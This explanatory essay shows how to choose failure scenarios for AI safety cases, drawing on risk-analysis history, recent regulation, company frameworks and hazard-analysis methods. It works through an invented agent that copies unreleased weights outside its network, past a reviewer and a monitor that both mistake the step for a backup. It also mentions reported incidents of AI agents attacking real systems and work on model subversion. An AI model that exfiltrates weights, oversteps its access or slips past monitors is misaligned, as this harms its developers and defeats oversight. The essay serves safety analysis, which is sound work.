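# Choosing the Failure Scenarios in an AI Safety Case, Including Failures of Safeguards

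## What a list of failure scenarios does in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system writes it, usually before a major decision such as opening a plant or releasing a product. Someone else, such as a regulator or an auditor, then reviews it. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades, and developers of advanced AI began to adopt the idea around 2024.

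*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. The paper's sample objective is that the system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is less than one in ten million per year. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who has access to the system and which protections are running. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

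A list of failure scenarios is part of the argument in a safety case. Nobody can show directly that a complex system will never do serious harm, because that claim covers everything that might ever happen to it. The developer therefore names the ways serious harm could come about and addresses them one at a time. The argument is that the system is safe because each listed scenario is unlikely or contained, and the list covers the scenarios that matter. People can test the first premise separately for each scenario. The second premise is a single claim about the list itself, and analyzing the listed scenarios doesn't support it, because one that was left out could still cause serious harm.

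### An example agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that works through tasks by itself by running commands and using tools, to run machine-learning experiments inside the company's network. The agent reads a researcher's request, writes the code, starts the job and writes up the results. This work gives it access to the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

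The company relies on four safeguards. Safety training makes the agent less likely to attempt anything harmful. Network isolation blocks connections to the internet. An automated monitor, itself an AI model, reads the agent's commands as they run and halts suspicious ones. Human reviewers approve each experiment's code before it runs and handle the monitor's alerts. The company, the agent and all the numbers given for them are invented, and the numbers only illustrate the reasoning. But the arrangement is fairly ordinary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

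With this agent in view, the basic terms are easy to place. A hazard is a source of danger, here a capable agent with access to valuable files. A loss is a harm that the company has decided it must prevent, such as outsiders getting hold of the weights. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. A failure scenario is a named sequence of events that leads from a starting fault or action to a defined loss. For instance:

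> An engineer changes a network setting and leaves one outbound route open. The agent, asked to speed up a slow experiment, finds the route and writes code that copies the weights to a faster rented computer outside the network. The reviewer mistakes the copying step for a routine backup and approves it, and the monitor also misclassifies it as a backup. The rented computer is poorly secured, and a stranger downloads the weights.

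Suppose the agent runs 1,000 experiments a month and, even after safety training, one in 1,000 includes a harmful attempt of this kind. That makes 12 attempts a year. If reviewers miss half of them, isolation lets through one in 100, and the monitor misses one in ten, the weights get out 0.006 times a year, or about once in 170 years. Multiplying these rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. In the scenario above they do not, because the reviewer and the monitor both miss the same innocent-looking step.

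### Risk as a set of triplets

The usual formal account of such lists comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* starts by separating hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it in the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one because the liner is a safeguard. Kaplan and Garrick express risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes but never zero. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is in less danger from it. On that view, a good scenario list gives some protection even before anyone acts on it.

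To analyse a risk, they continue, is to answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a likelihood *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Three lines of the set for the example agent might look like this. The last column adds up the frequencies from the bottom to give the number of times a year the company should expect a loss of at least that size.

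| Scenario | Times a year | Loss | Times a year, this loss or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes another team's results | 0.5 | $100,000 | 0.806 |
| The agent ruins a large training run | 0.3 | $10 million | 0.306 |
| The agent copies weights to an outside computer | 0.006 | $500 million | 0.006 |

Plotting the last column against the loss gives a descending staircase, and Kaplan and Garrick treat that whole curve as the risk. They reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it gives the same value to losses as different as those in the second and third lines. Each comes to $3 million a year, but the company can absorb a ruined training run every few years and might not survive the theft. Both definitions are still in use, and TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk* presents them side by side.

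Their paper's second refinement, which matters a good deal for AI, is to replace each *p* with a spread of possible frequencies, weighted by how plausible each one is, because usually nobody knows the true frequency. If the example company's network isolation lets through one attempt in ten instead of one in 100, the theft happens about once in 17 years. A safety case that gives only "0.006" leaves out this possibility.

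Kaplan and Garrick observe that each entry in a list of scenarios is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes and kinds, each causing slightly different damage. Grouping scenarios this way makes a finite list possible, but a careless analyst can overlook a dangerous variant because its category sounds mild. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick also define a hazard as the set of scenarios and their consequences, without the likelihoods. By that standard, a document that describes what an AI system might do and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is, describes hazards rather than risk.

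### The "other" category

Kaplan and Garrick were also responding to criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that estimated the risk from American nuclear plants by working through accident scenarios. Critics argued, in effect, that an analysis can cover only a finite number of the infinitely many possible scenarios, so the danger lies in the ones nobody has thought of.

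The two authors accept that some scenarios go unlisted, but argue that this is also true of every alternative to building a reactor, including doing nothing, so the objection cannot by itself count against reactors. This is right, but the argument works best when the options are about equally well understood. A new kind of system may well have more unlisted scenarios than the familiar one it replaces.

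Their other reply is to add one more category, s_{N+1}, which holds every scenario not otherwise on the list. This makes the list logically complete, and the worry about things nobody has thought of becomes a question about what probability to give that category. There is always at least some evidence to go on, because nothing in the category has happened yet, or it would have its own line. The analyst can use this evidence through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The analyst starts with a range of possible frequencies for the category, then treats the higher ones as less plausible because they would probably have produced an event in the years of operation so far.

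Kaplan and Garrick admit that ending the list with a category for all other scenarios looks like a trick, and insist that it is slightly more than one. That seems fair, because it forces the writer of a safety case to enter something for the scenarios the list leaves out. But a short record gives only weak evidence about that category, and an agent that a company switched on three months ago has almost no record. The count of zero unlisted failures is also partly an artefact, since analysts move each surprise onto the list as soon as it happens, which empties the category again. Garrick said in a later talk that if he had to name one criticism of quantitative risk analysis above all others, it would be incompleteness.

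An early AI counterpart is the workstream that OpenAI set up in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, to look for "unknown unknowns" alongside the risk categories it tracked. Such a search is a useful way to shrink the last line, but it doesn't establish how much risk remains there.

### From reactors to AI

Before anyone assigned probabilities to reactor accidents, regulators required designers to show that a plant would withstand a fixed list of postulated accidents, including a sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. This list is called the plant's design basis, and whoever writes it decides, in practice, what "safe" means for that plant.

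The British safety-case tradition moved much of that work to the operator. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal start to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining its system as a whole. Under a safety-case regime, the company has to make the argument itself, which includes writing the list of failure scenarios. The people who know the system best therefore do the thinking, but they also benefit from keeping the list short. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe that they do, and some critics think they breed false assurance.

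The proposals for AI came in 2024. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, began a programme of safety-case "sketches" for models more advanced than any that then existed. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included versions of the idea in their plans for highly capable models. Feakins and colleagues, from the older safety-engineering tradition, think that much of this work uses the term "safety case" without the method behind it. As they see it, AI researchers tend to write the case at the end, when the model is ready to deploy, and to base it on tests that found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that crash-free test flights are only one part of the argument. Their criticism applies directly to scenario lists, because engineers need to draw up a list early if it is to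 change the design rather than only describe it.

OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026 after an accident, much as had happened in industry. In July, AI agents that the company was running hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

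On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no developer should continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Several senior leaders would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

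The guidelines include an item on the completeness of residual risk. Commenting on that item in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he still worried about "the enumeration pattern". He did not elaborate, but his worry sounds like the old objection to the Reactor Safety Study.

By November OpenAI was writing of "our safety cases" as things that existed. The phrase comes from its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is to examine four claims:

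- Training did not reward the model for subversion, that is, for covertly working against its developers.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first three support "unlikely" and the last supports "contained". All four concern one family of scenarios, so even perfect results would not show which other scenarios belong on the list.

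### Capabilities, harms and scenarios

AI companies publish several kinds of list that are easy to confuse. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is organised by capability, meaning what a model can do. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at "Critical" the safeguards must already be in place during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, follows Californian and EU rules and is organised by harm. The EU's code of practice names four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The categories overlap, since "cyber" is a capability in one OpenAI framework and a harm in the other.

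A scenario connects the two, and it is the only one of the three with room for a safeguard that fails. For the example agent:

| Kind of list | Sample entry | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The agent can break into network software | Drop every scenario that needs this skill, if tests show that the agent lacks it |
| Harms | Outsiders obtain unreleased model weights | Decide which losses the case must cover |
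| Scenarios | The agent copies weights out through a route left open, and neither reviewer nor monitor objects | Estimate how often this happens and see which safeguard would stop it |

A capability list can rule out whole families of failure scenarios at once, as long as the model lacks the capabilities on it. The sample case in Buhl and colleagues rests on an inability argument of this kind, in which experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities and tests show that the model stays below them. Risk identification serves only as supporting evidence for where the red lines go. In 2024, AISI thought such arguments were enough for certain severe risks from the models of the day, such as irreversible loss of control, but that more capable models might need a different kind. Astra's approach to the "Critical" threshold shows how an inability argument can stop working. Once a model has a dangerous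 capability, the developer must argue from what the model is likely to do with it and what would stop the model, which means arguing from scenarios.

However strong the model is, capability lists can also miss failures that don't depend on the listed capabilities. The agent in the example found an open route and copied some files without breaking into anything, so a score of zero on a hacking test would not have made that scenario any less likely.

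## Setting the boundary: which harms, systems and stages the list must cover

Before writing any scenarios, a developer has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count, and whether the case covers only released models or also those it keeps for itself. It also has to decide whether the case starts with training or with launch, and when it expires. A narrow boundary lets a small team study each scenario properly. But nobody estimates the probability of a scenario outside the boundary, so the team can leave out something dangerous without anyone having argued that it is safe.

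### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Following a code of practice is one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

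The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk on its list. To make the list, the company first identifies risks that could stem from its model, drawing on five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and on incidents and near misses. It then works out which of these risks are systemic. The list must also include the code's four named areas, such as cyber offence and loss of control, whatever the company finds.

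The glossary broadly defines such a scenario as one "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", so a company could write very few or very many. The requirement matters mainly because later steps depend on the scenarios. The company has to base its risk modelling on them, and its testers must match the skills of the attackers they describe when trying to draw out a dangerous capability. The tests may therefore miss any attacker the scenarios leave out. The code also calls for a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", which is hard to set without scenarios in which safeguards fail.

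California's SB 53 works by definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

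- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law leaves out lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also leaves out information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

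New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. Lawmakers replaced the act's own harm term with California's (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and the bill uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

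Both states require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that covers capability thresholds, mitigations and the risks of internal use, but neither asks for scenarios. A company could meet that requirement with a capability list that omits the example agent's open network route.

### How large a loss has to be

The threshold of 50 people has no special standing. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The companies also use far higher thresholds of their own. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and leaves the statutory thresholds to separate compliance documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a numerical threshold for severe harm since April 2025, which is quoted in Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial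 intelligence* (2026).

| Document | Losses that count |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Significant harm that can spread at scale; no number |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
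| Anthropic's February risk report | Harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

A high threshold has an advantage, because evidence about extreme events is scarce and takes months to assemble. But the theft of the example company's weights would cause a $500 million loss, which is below every number in the table. If the company copied its boundary from the law, it might not write a scenario for the loss it fears most.

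A theft of the weights could pass the legal threshold if the scenario continues until the stranger who downloads them uses the model against a power grid. The company can't trace every consequence of every theft, so it makes sense to count the theft itself as a loss and set its own threshold well below the legal one. The single-incident rule is another reason for a lower threshold, since fifty separate thefts of $50 million each would cost $2.5 billion without any of them reaching the legal threshold.

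What a risk is measured against matters as well as its size. Anthropic reports both the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk the world would face if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The added risk can fall simply because competitors release equally dangerous systems, so a safety case that gives only the added risk could look better each year while the total risk grows.

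### Released models, internal models and tests

The legal rules select models by the amount of computing power used to train them. The EU threshold was 10²⁵ operations in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). California and New York use 10²⁶ and include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. This measure is convenient for regulators because a company can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on training compute.

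Most developers run several models at once, and writing a separate case for each would waste effort. The EU code lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different scenarios. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models together. Once the company has shown that the most capable one is safe and put similar safeguards on the other two, those need little work of their own. But the company must still check the condition about scenarios, which is easy to overlook, because a small model can be weaker on every benchmark and still run somewhere the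 large one doesn't, such as a platform without filters.

This kind of argument extends to weaker models but not to stronger ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes Anthropic's February argument as covering Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. The argument therefore did not cover the next model, Mythos Preview, which was a much larger step up in capability than usual.

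Companies disagree most about models they never release. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal ones, with respect to risks from circumventing oversight. SB 53 is broader. It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use generally, and mentions circumventing oversight only as an example. The difference would matter for the example agent, which never leaves the company. It copied the weights after a reviewer had approved the code, so one could argue that it did not circumvent oversight.

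Anthropic has instead widened its boundary. Its 2025 pilot report covered misaligned actions by a single model, Opus 4, whereas the February report covers all the company's activities, including models it runs only internally. A single-model report is easier to write and check, but the wider boundary soon proved useful. The August report had to address Model 2, an internal model that was probably Anthropic's most capable. A list limited to released models would have omitted it, because the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

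The list must also cover testing. Under both state laws, giving a model to an outside party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so the duty to publish a report at launch does not yet apply. The EU code, however, covers a model's whole life, including development before it reaches the market.

Events in 2026 support the EU's choice. Claude models attacked real systems during cyber exercises, and according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the first incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and that the safeguards on its released models would have added a layer of defence that the tests lacked. Both points may be right, and the second is a good reason to list testing separately, because a model under test can have instructions to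 attack something and fewer safeguards than customers' models. Anthropic later paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Whose actions start a scenario

A model can cause harm because it pursues a bad goal, because it makes a mistake, or because someone deliberately misuses it. Safety cases often cover only some of these causes. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 covers only threats that the model's own actions largely cause, and excludes those where people intend the harm. This split is sensible because evidence about a model's goals has little to do with evidence about criminals. But it works only if another document covers the excluded threats, and the two documents can still miss scenarios that combine both kinds of threat, such as a thief exploiting an agent's mistake.

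Whether the list should cover mistakes is harder to decide. The threat model in the February report included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August Anthropic had excluded sloppy code and honest errors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks this is wrong because much of the harm he saw in OpenAI's failures that summer was incidental to the pursuit of something else. The example agent's case supports his view, since the agent copied the weights to speed up an experiment, and a list restricted to intentional harm might well omit that scenario.

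Anthropic also excludes some attackers. Its stronger protections, called ASL-3, do not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. According to the February report, defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with novel methods would take more security investment than the company has achieved. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary by what its safeguards can do, even though the excluded attackers could be the ones who most want the model weights. A developer in this position should record these attackers as a risk it has accepted. Otherwise, readers may think the attackers were left out because nobody is trying to steal the weights, rather than because the safeguards are limited.

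### How long the case lasts

Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months. The August report describes the company as of July 15, a month before publication. Mowshowitz notes that it assesses misalignment only in models that existed by then, although it includes ways those models could make later ones misaligned. He would have liked some projection, but accepts the restriction because the report is already 186 pages long.

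The EU code requires more foresight. When companies review their safety frameworks, they must consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. For each model, they must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Stating these conditions is more useful than setting an expiry date alone, because a company can give an agent new tools or access the day after it signs the safety case.

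The length of the period also affects the probabilities. At 0.006 thefts a year, the chance that the example agent loses the weights is 0.15% over three months and about 6% over ten years. A safety case that covers a short period should therefore also give the yearly rate. Otherwise, a risk that the company renews every quarter will look negligible each time.

### Cyber risk in Anthropic's reports

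The February report has four main threat models:

- sabotage by AI models
- automated research and development
- known chemical and biological weapons
- new chemical and biological weapons

In August the first became "misalignment in high-stakes settings". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security reading of the document, still lists four, and cyberattacks are not among them.

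Mowshowitz finds it odd "even now" that the report leaves out cyber risk. He says the company left it out because it doesn't consider cyber risk catastrophic enough on its own. He understands the argument but thinks a risk report has to deal with the subject in practice. The company's reason fits the selection criteria Anthropic published in February, which give preference to threats that combine high damage with high likelihood, that AI clearly makes worse, and that look plausible beside historical cases. Although the report omits the subject, Anthropic has a team that monitors the use of its models in cyberattacks.

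If "catastrophic" means destabilising global systems, few past cyberattacks qualify, but the same is true of sabotage, which the report includes. Altering the results of safety research kills nobody directly. Anthropic includes sabotage because it could raise the likelihood of another catastrophe by half or more, and it reasons that the expected harm would then be about half as large as that of the catastrophe. It could apply the same calculation to cyberattacks, since an attack might release dangerous weights or disable the defences against some other disaster. Cyberattacks might still fall short, but the argument that they are not catastrophic "on their own" isn't enough to exclude them.

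OpenAI, by contrast, includes cyber offence as one of the four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework, and in August Axios reported that doubts about Astra's cyber capabilities were slowing its release. Leaving cyberattacks out also affects Anthropic's overall verdict. In February the company judged, based on low risks in its priority threat models, that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. That judgement did not count any risk that cyberattacks added.

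### Orphan risks and the case for a short list

Maynard sees a general pattern behind such omissions. He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. In his account, a risk tends to stay in a company's own framework if it passes four filters: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Risks that don't pass can become "orphan risks", which matter to society but have no settled place in the company's commitments. His term "safety differential" refers to the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it.

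Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped it from the April 2025 version as unsuited to a framework for specified severe harms, and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI brought much of it back as "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. Maynard finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown by then, but the law had changed.

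This is good evidence that a company's list reflects more than the size of the dangers. It is weaker evidence that companies ignore orphan risks altogether. Maynard says that most, but not all, of the frameworks companies choose for themselves omit harmful manipulation, and OpenAI kept handling persuasion by other means. A legal requirement doesn't guarantee much analysis either. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but gives no such estimate for manipulation, where it says its work is still at an early stage. It argues, perhaps correctly, that monitoring after release is a better answer to influence operations than testing before release.

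Anthropic argues the opposite, that focusing on a few risks is a more promising way to develop robust safeguards, which often carry over to other risks, than dividing its attention among many. This is a persuasive argument about how to use researchers' time. Each of the eight pathways in its misalignment analysis gets far more scrutiny than it would if there were 80. But it takes almost no work to add a line for each harm left out, giving the reason and naming whoever handles it. A reviewer can then challenge the omission, which is difficult when the harm isn't mentioned at all.

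### A boundary for the example agent

The example company's list includes any serious injury, any loss of $1 million or more, and any escape of unreleased weights. It therefore leaves out the deletion of another team's results, a $100,000 loss, but includes the ruined training run and the theft. The list covers deliberate harm and honest mistakes by the agent, as well as harm caused by careless employees and ordinary thieves. The company excludes foreign intelligence services and records them as an accepted risk. The case applies for six months, or until someone changes the agent's model, tools or access.

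That leaves the surfaces, the places and channels where the agent can act. Suppose contractors use an outside platform to rate the agent's answers during training and later to check its write-ups. Suppose also that testers switch off the monitor and skip human review to see what the agent will try. Outside platforms are easy to forget. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run on some contractor traffic for eleven months.

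| Stage | Research network | Test environment | Contractor platform | Public interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Covered: safety training unfinished | Unused | Covered: no monitor or reviewer | Unused |
| Testing | Unused | Covered: network isolation, but no monitor or reviewer | Unused | Unused |
| Internal use | Covered: all four safeguards | Unused | Covered: safety training only | Unused |
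| Release | Unused | Unused | Unused | Excluded: any release plan reopens the case |

"Unused" is a claim about the world, and the company needs access records to support it. "Excluded" is a decision, which needs a reason.

The earlier estimate of 0.006 thefts a year covers only a small part of the scope set out in the table. It applies only when reviewers, isolation and the monitor are all working, which is true only of internal use on the research network. If testers provoke 100 escape attempts a year and isolation lets one in 100 through, the agent gets out of the test environment about once a year.

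## Generating candidate scenarios

The example company has decided which losses, stages and surfaces its list must cover, but hasn't yet written it. The easiest way to start is to have a few knowledgeable people write down what worries them, but people tend to think of recent accidents and their own specialties, and afterwards nobody can tell which parts of the system they never considered. The older safety industries therefore use procedures that take analysts through a system in a fixed order. Depending on the method, the analysts start from a loss, from the system's parts, from its intended functions or from the commands that people and machines give each other.

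The company will drop many of the candidates later, so including an implausible one does little harm at this stage. It can keep all the candidates in a hazard log, Feakins and colleagues' term for a running record of hazards. Companies can also use the log to assign follow-up work.

### Working down from a loss

A fault tree has one unwanted event at the top. The analyst writes its direct causes underneath, then the causes of those causes, and stops at basic events that need no further explanation, such as a wrong setting. The levels are connected by OR gates, where any one of the causes is enough, and AND gates, where all of them must occur together.

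For the example agent, the top event is that unreleased weights leave the company's network. An OR gate leads to three branches: an employee takes them, a hacker breaks in, or the agent copies them out. The agent's branch is an AND gate with four basic events:

- The agent writes code that copies the weights to an outside computer.
- The reviewer approves the code.
- An outbound route is open.
- The monitor does not halt the copy.

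Engineers call this group a minimal cut set because the four events together cause the top event and preventing any one of them blocks this path. An employee or a hacker could still take the weights another way. Multiplying the rates of the four events gave the earlier estimate of 0.006 thefts a year.

Since the reviewer and the monitor both mistook the copying step for a backup, the analyst can replace their two mistakes with a single event, "the copying step looks like a backup". The cut set then has three events instead of four. If the monitor misses everything the reviewer misses, the estimate rises tenfold to 0.06 thefts a year. The analyst can easily see the effect of a shared cause in the tree, but someone has to think of the cause first.

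A master logic diagram also works down from a loss, but the analyst stops sooner, at the faults or actions that could start a scenario. In a nuclear plant, the analyst might go from a release of radioactivity to a damaged core, then to lost cooling, and finally to a broken pipe or a failed pump. For the example company, the path might run from escaped weights to the places that hold copies, and from there to starting events such as a changed network setting or a contractor's stolen password. The analyst then takes the resulting list of starting events and follows each one forward through the safeguards to see where it could lead.

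*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) gives two reasons why fault trees can fall short for AI. Engineers can't easily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way they divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. An AI system can also find new ways to fail that its designers didn't include in the tree. The first problem is manageable if the analyst treats the model as one box and draws the tree around it, as in the example. The second is more serious, because an agent looking for a faster way to run an experiment is, in effect, searching for cut sets that are missing from the tree.

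### Working up from the parts

In failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, the analysts start with the parts and ask what happens if each one fails. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, set out five steps:

1. Divide the system into subsystems and components.
2. State what each component is supposed to do.
3. List the ways it could fail, with the cause and effect of each.
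4. Score the risk of each failure.
5. Choose measures to prevent the failure or limit its effects.

They carried out the first four steps on a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One failure mode was unnecessary braking. A software defect in measuring brake pressure could cause it, and the effect could be a crash.

The score is the product of three ratings from 1 to 5, for severity, probability and detectability, so it runs from 1 to 125. A rare disaster can therefore get the same score as a frequent nuisance. Teams need to check which way the detectability scale runs. Usually, a failure that is hard to detect gets a high rating, which raises its score. But on the scale that Sulaman and colleagues describe, a 5 means that existing controls are very likely to detect the cause. Multiplying by that rating would lower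 the priority of the failures that are hardest to detect.

Three rows for the example agent might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect if the other parts work |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | A route stays open after a settings change | Small: the reviewer or the monitor probably stops the copy |
| Review queue | A job starts before anyone approves it | Small: isolation blocks the connection |
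| Monitor | It classifies a harmful command as a backup | Small: the reviewer may catch it, and isolation blocks the connection |

Each row looks tolerable on its own, but the theft happens when several of these safeguards fail to stop the same attempt. Sulaman and colleagues describe the restriction to single causes as a general limitation of FMEA and note that fault trees can compensate for it. FMEA is good at making the team examine every part, including routine ones such as the review queue that nobody would have raised in a meeting about rogue AI.

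### Guide words

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team of five or six people from different disciplines takes one function at a time and asks how its result could deviate from what the designers intended. A leader keeps the team to a fixed set of guide words. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* reports that developers of mining machinery and construction equipment have used the method successfully.

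Suppose the example team takes the function "the agent copies an experiment's data to a faster computer inside the network":

| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The agent copies nothing, and the experiment runs on old data |
| More | It copies the whole folder, including another team's model weights |
| Part of | It copies the data but not the access restrictions on them |
| Reverse | It brings files from the other computer into the research folder |
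| Other than | It copies the data to a computer outside the network |
| Early | It copies the data before the reviewer has approved the code |

The "more" and "other than" rows together describe the theft, and the team could find them without knowing anything about hacking or misaligned goals. But the team needs a stated function to start from. A chemical plant has drawings that show what should flow through each pipe, whereas the example agent decides for itself how to speed up an experiment. If nobody listed "copies data to a faster computer" as a function, the team has nothing to apply the guide words to. It therefore helps to take an agent's functions from logs of its actions as well as from its specification.

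### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method for analyzing accidents in which nothing breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as the test plan required. The software on the pilot's aircraft could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, so the software fired a live missile instead. The software did what its designers had built it to do, much as the example agent did when it found a faster computer.

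Leveson and Thomas argue that older methods analyze a system's parts separately and combine the results, which works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together. In STPA, a four-step method, analysts treat safety as a problem of control. They look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and then for reasons someone or something might give them.

**Losses and hazards.** The company first names the losses it wants to prevent, here the three from its boundary: serious injury, a loss of $1 million or more, and the escape of unreleased weights. It then lists the hazards, which STPA defines as states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. "Outsiders can reach unreleased weights" is a hazard because the weights will escape if somebody looks for them. "An engineer leaves a route open" is only one cause of that state, and starting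 with it would draw attention away from the other causes. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping the hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Negating each hazard gives a design rule, such as "outsiders must not be able to reach unreleased weights".

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a map of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The map should include people and organisations as well as software. Each controller has a process model, a picture of what is going on that may be wrong.

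| Controller | Commands | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Open or close network routes | Connection logs |
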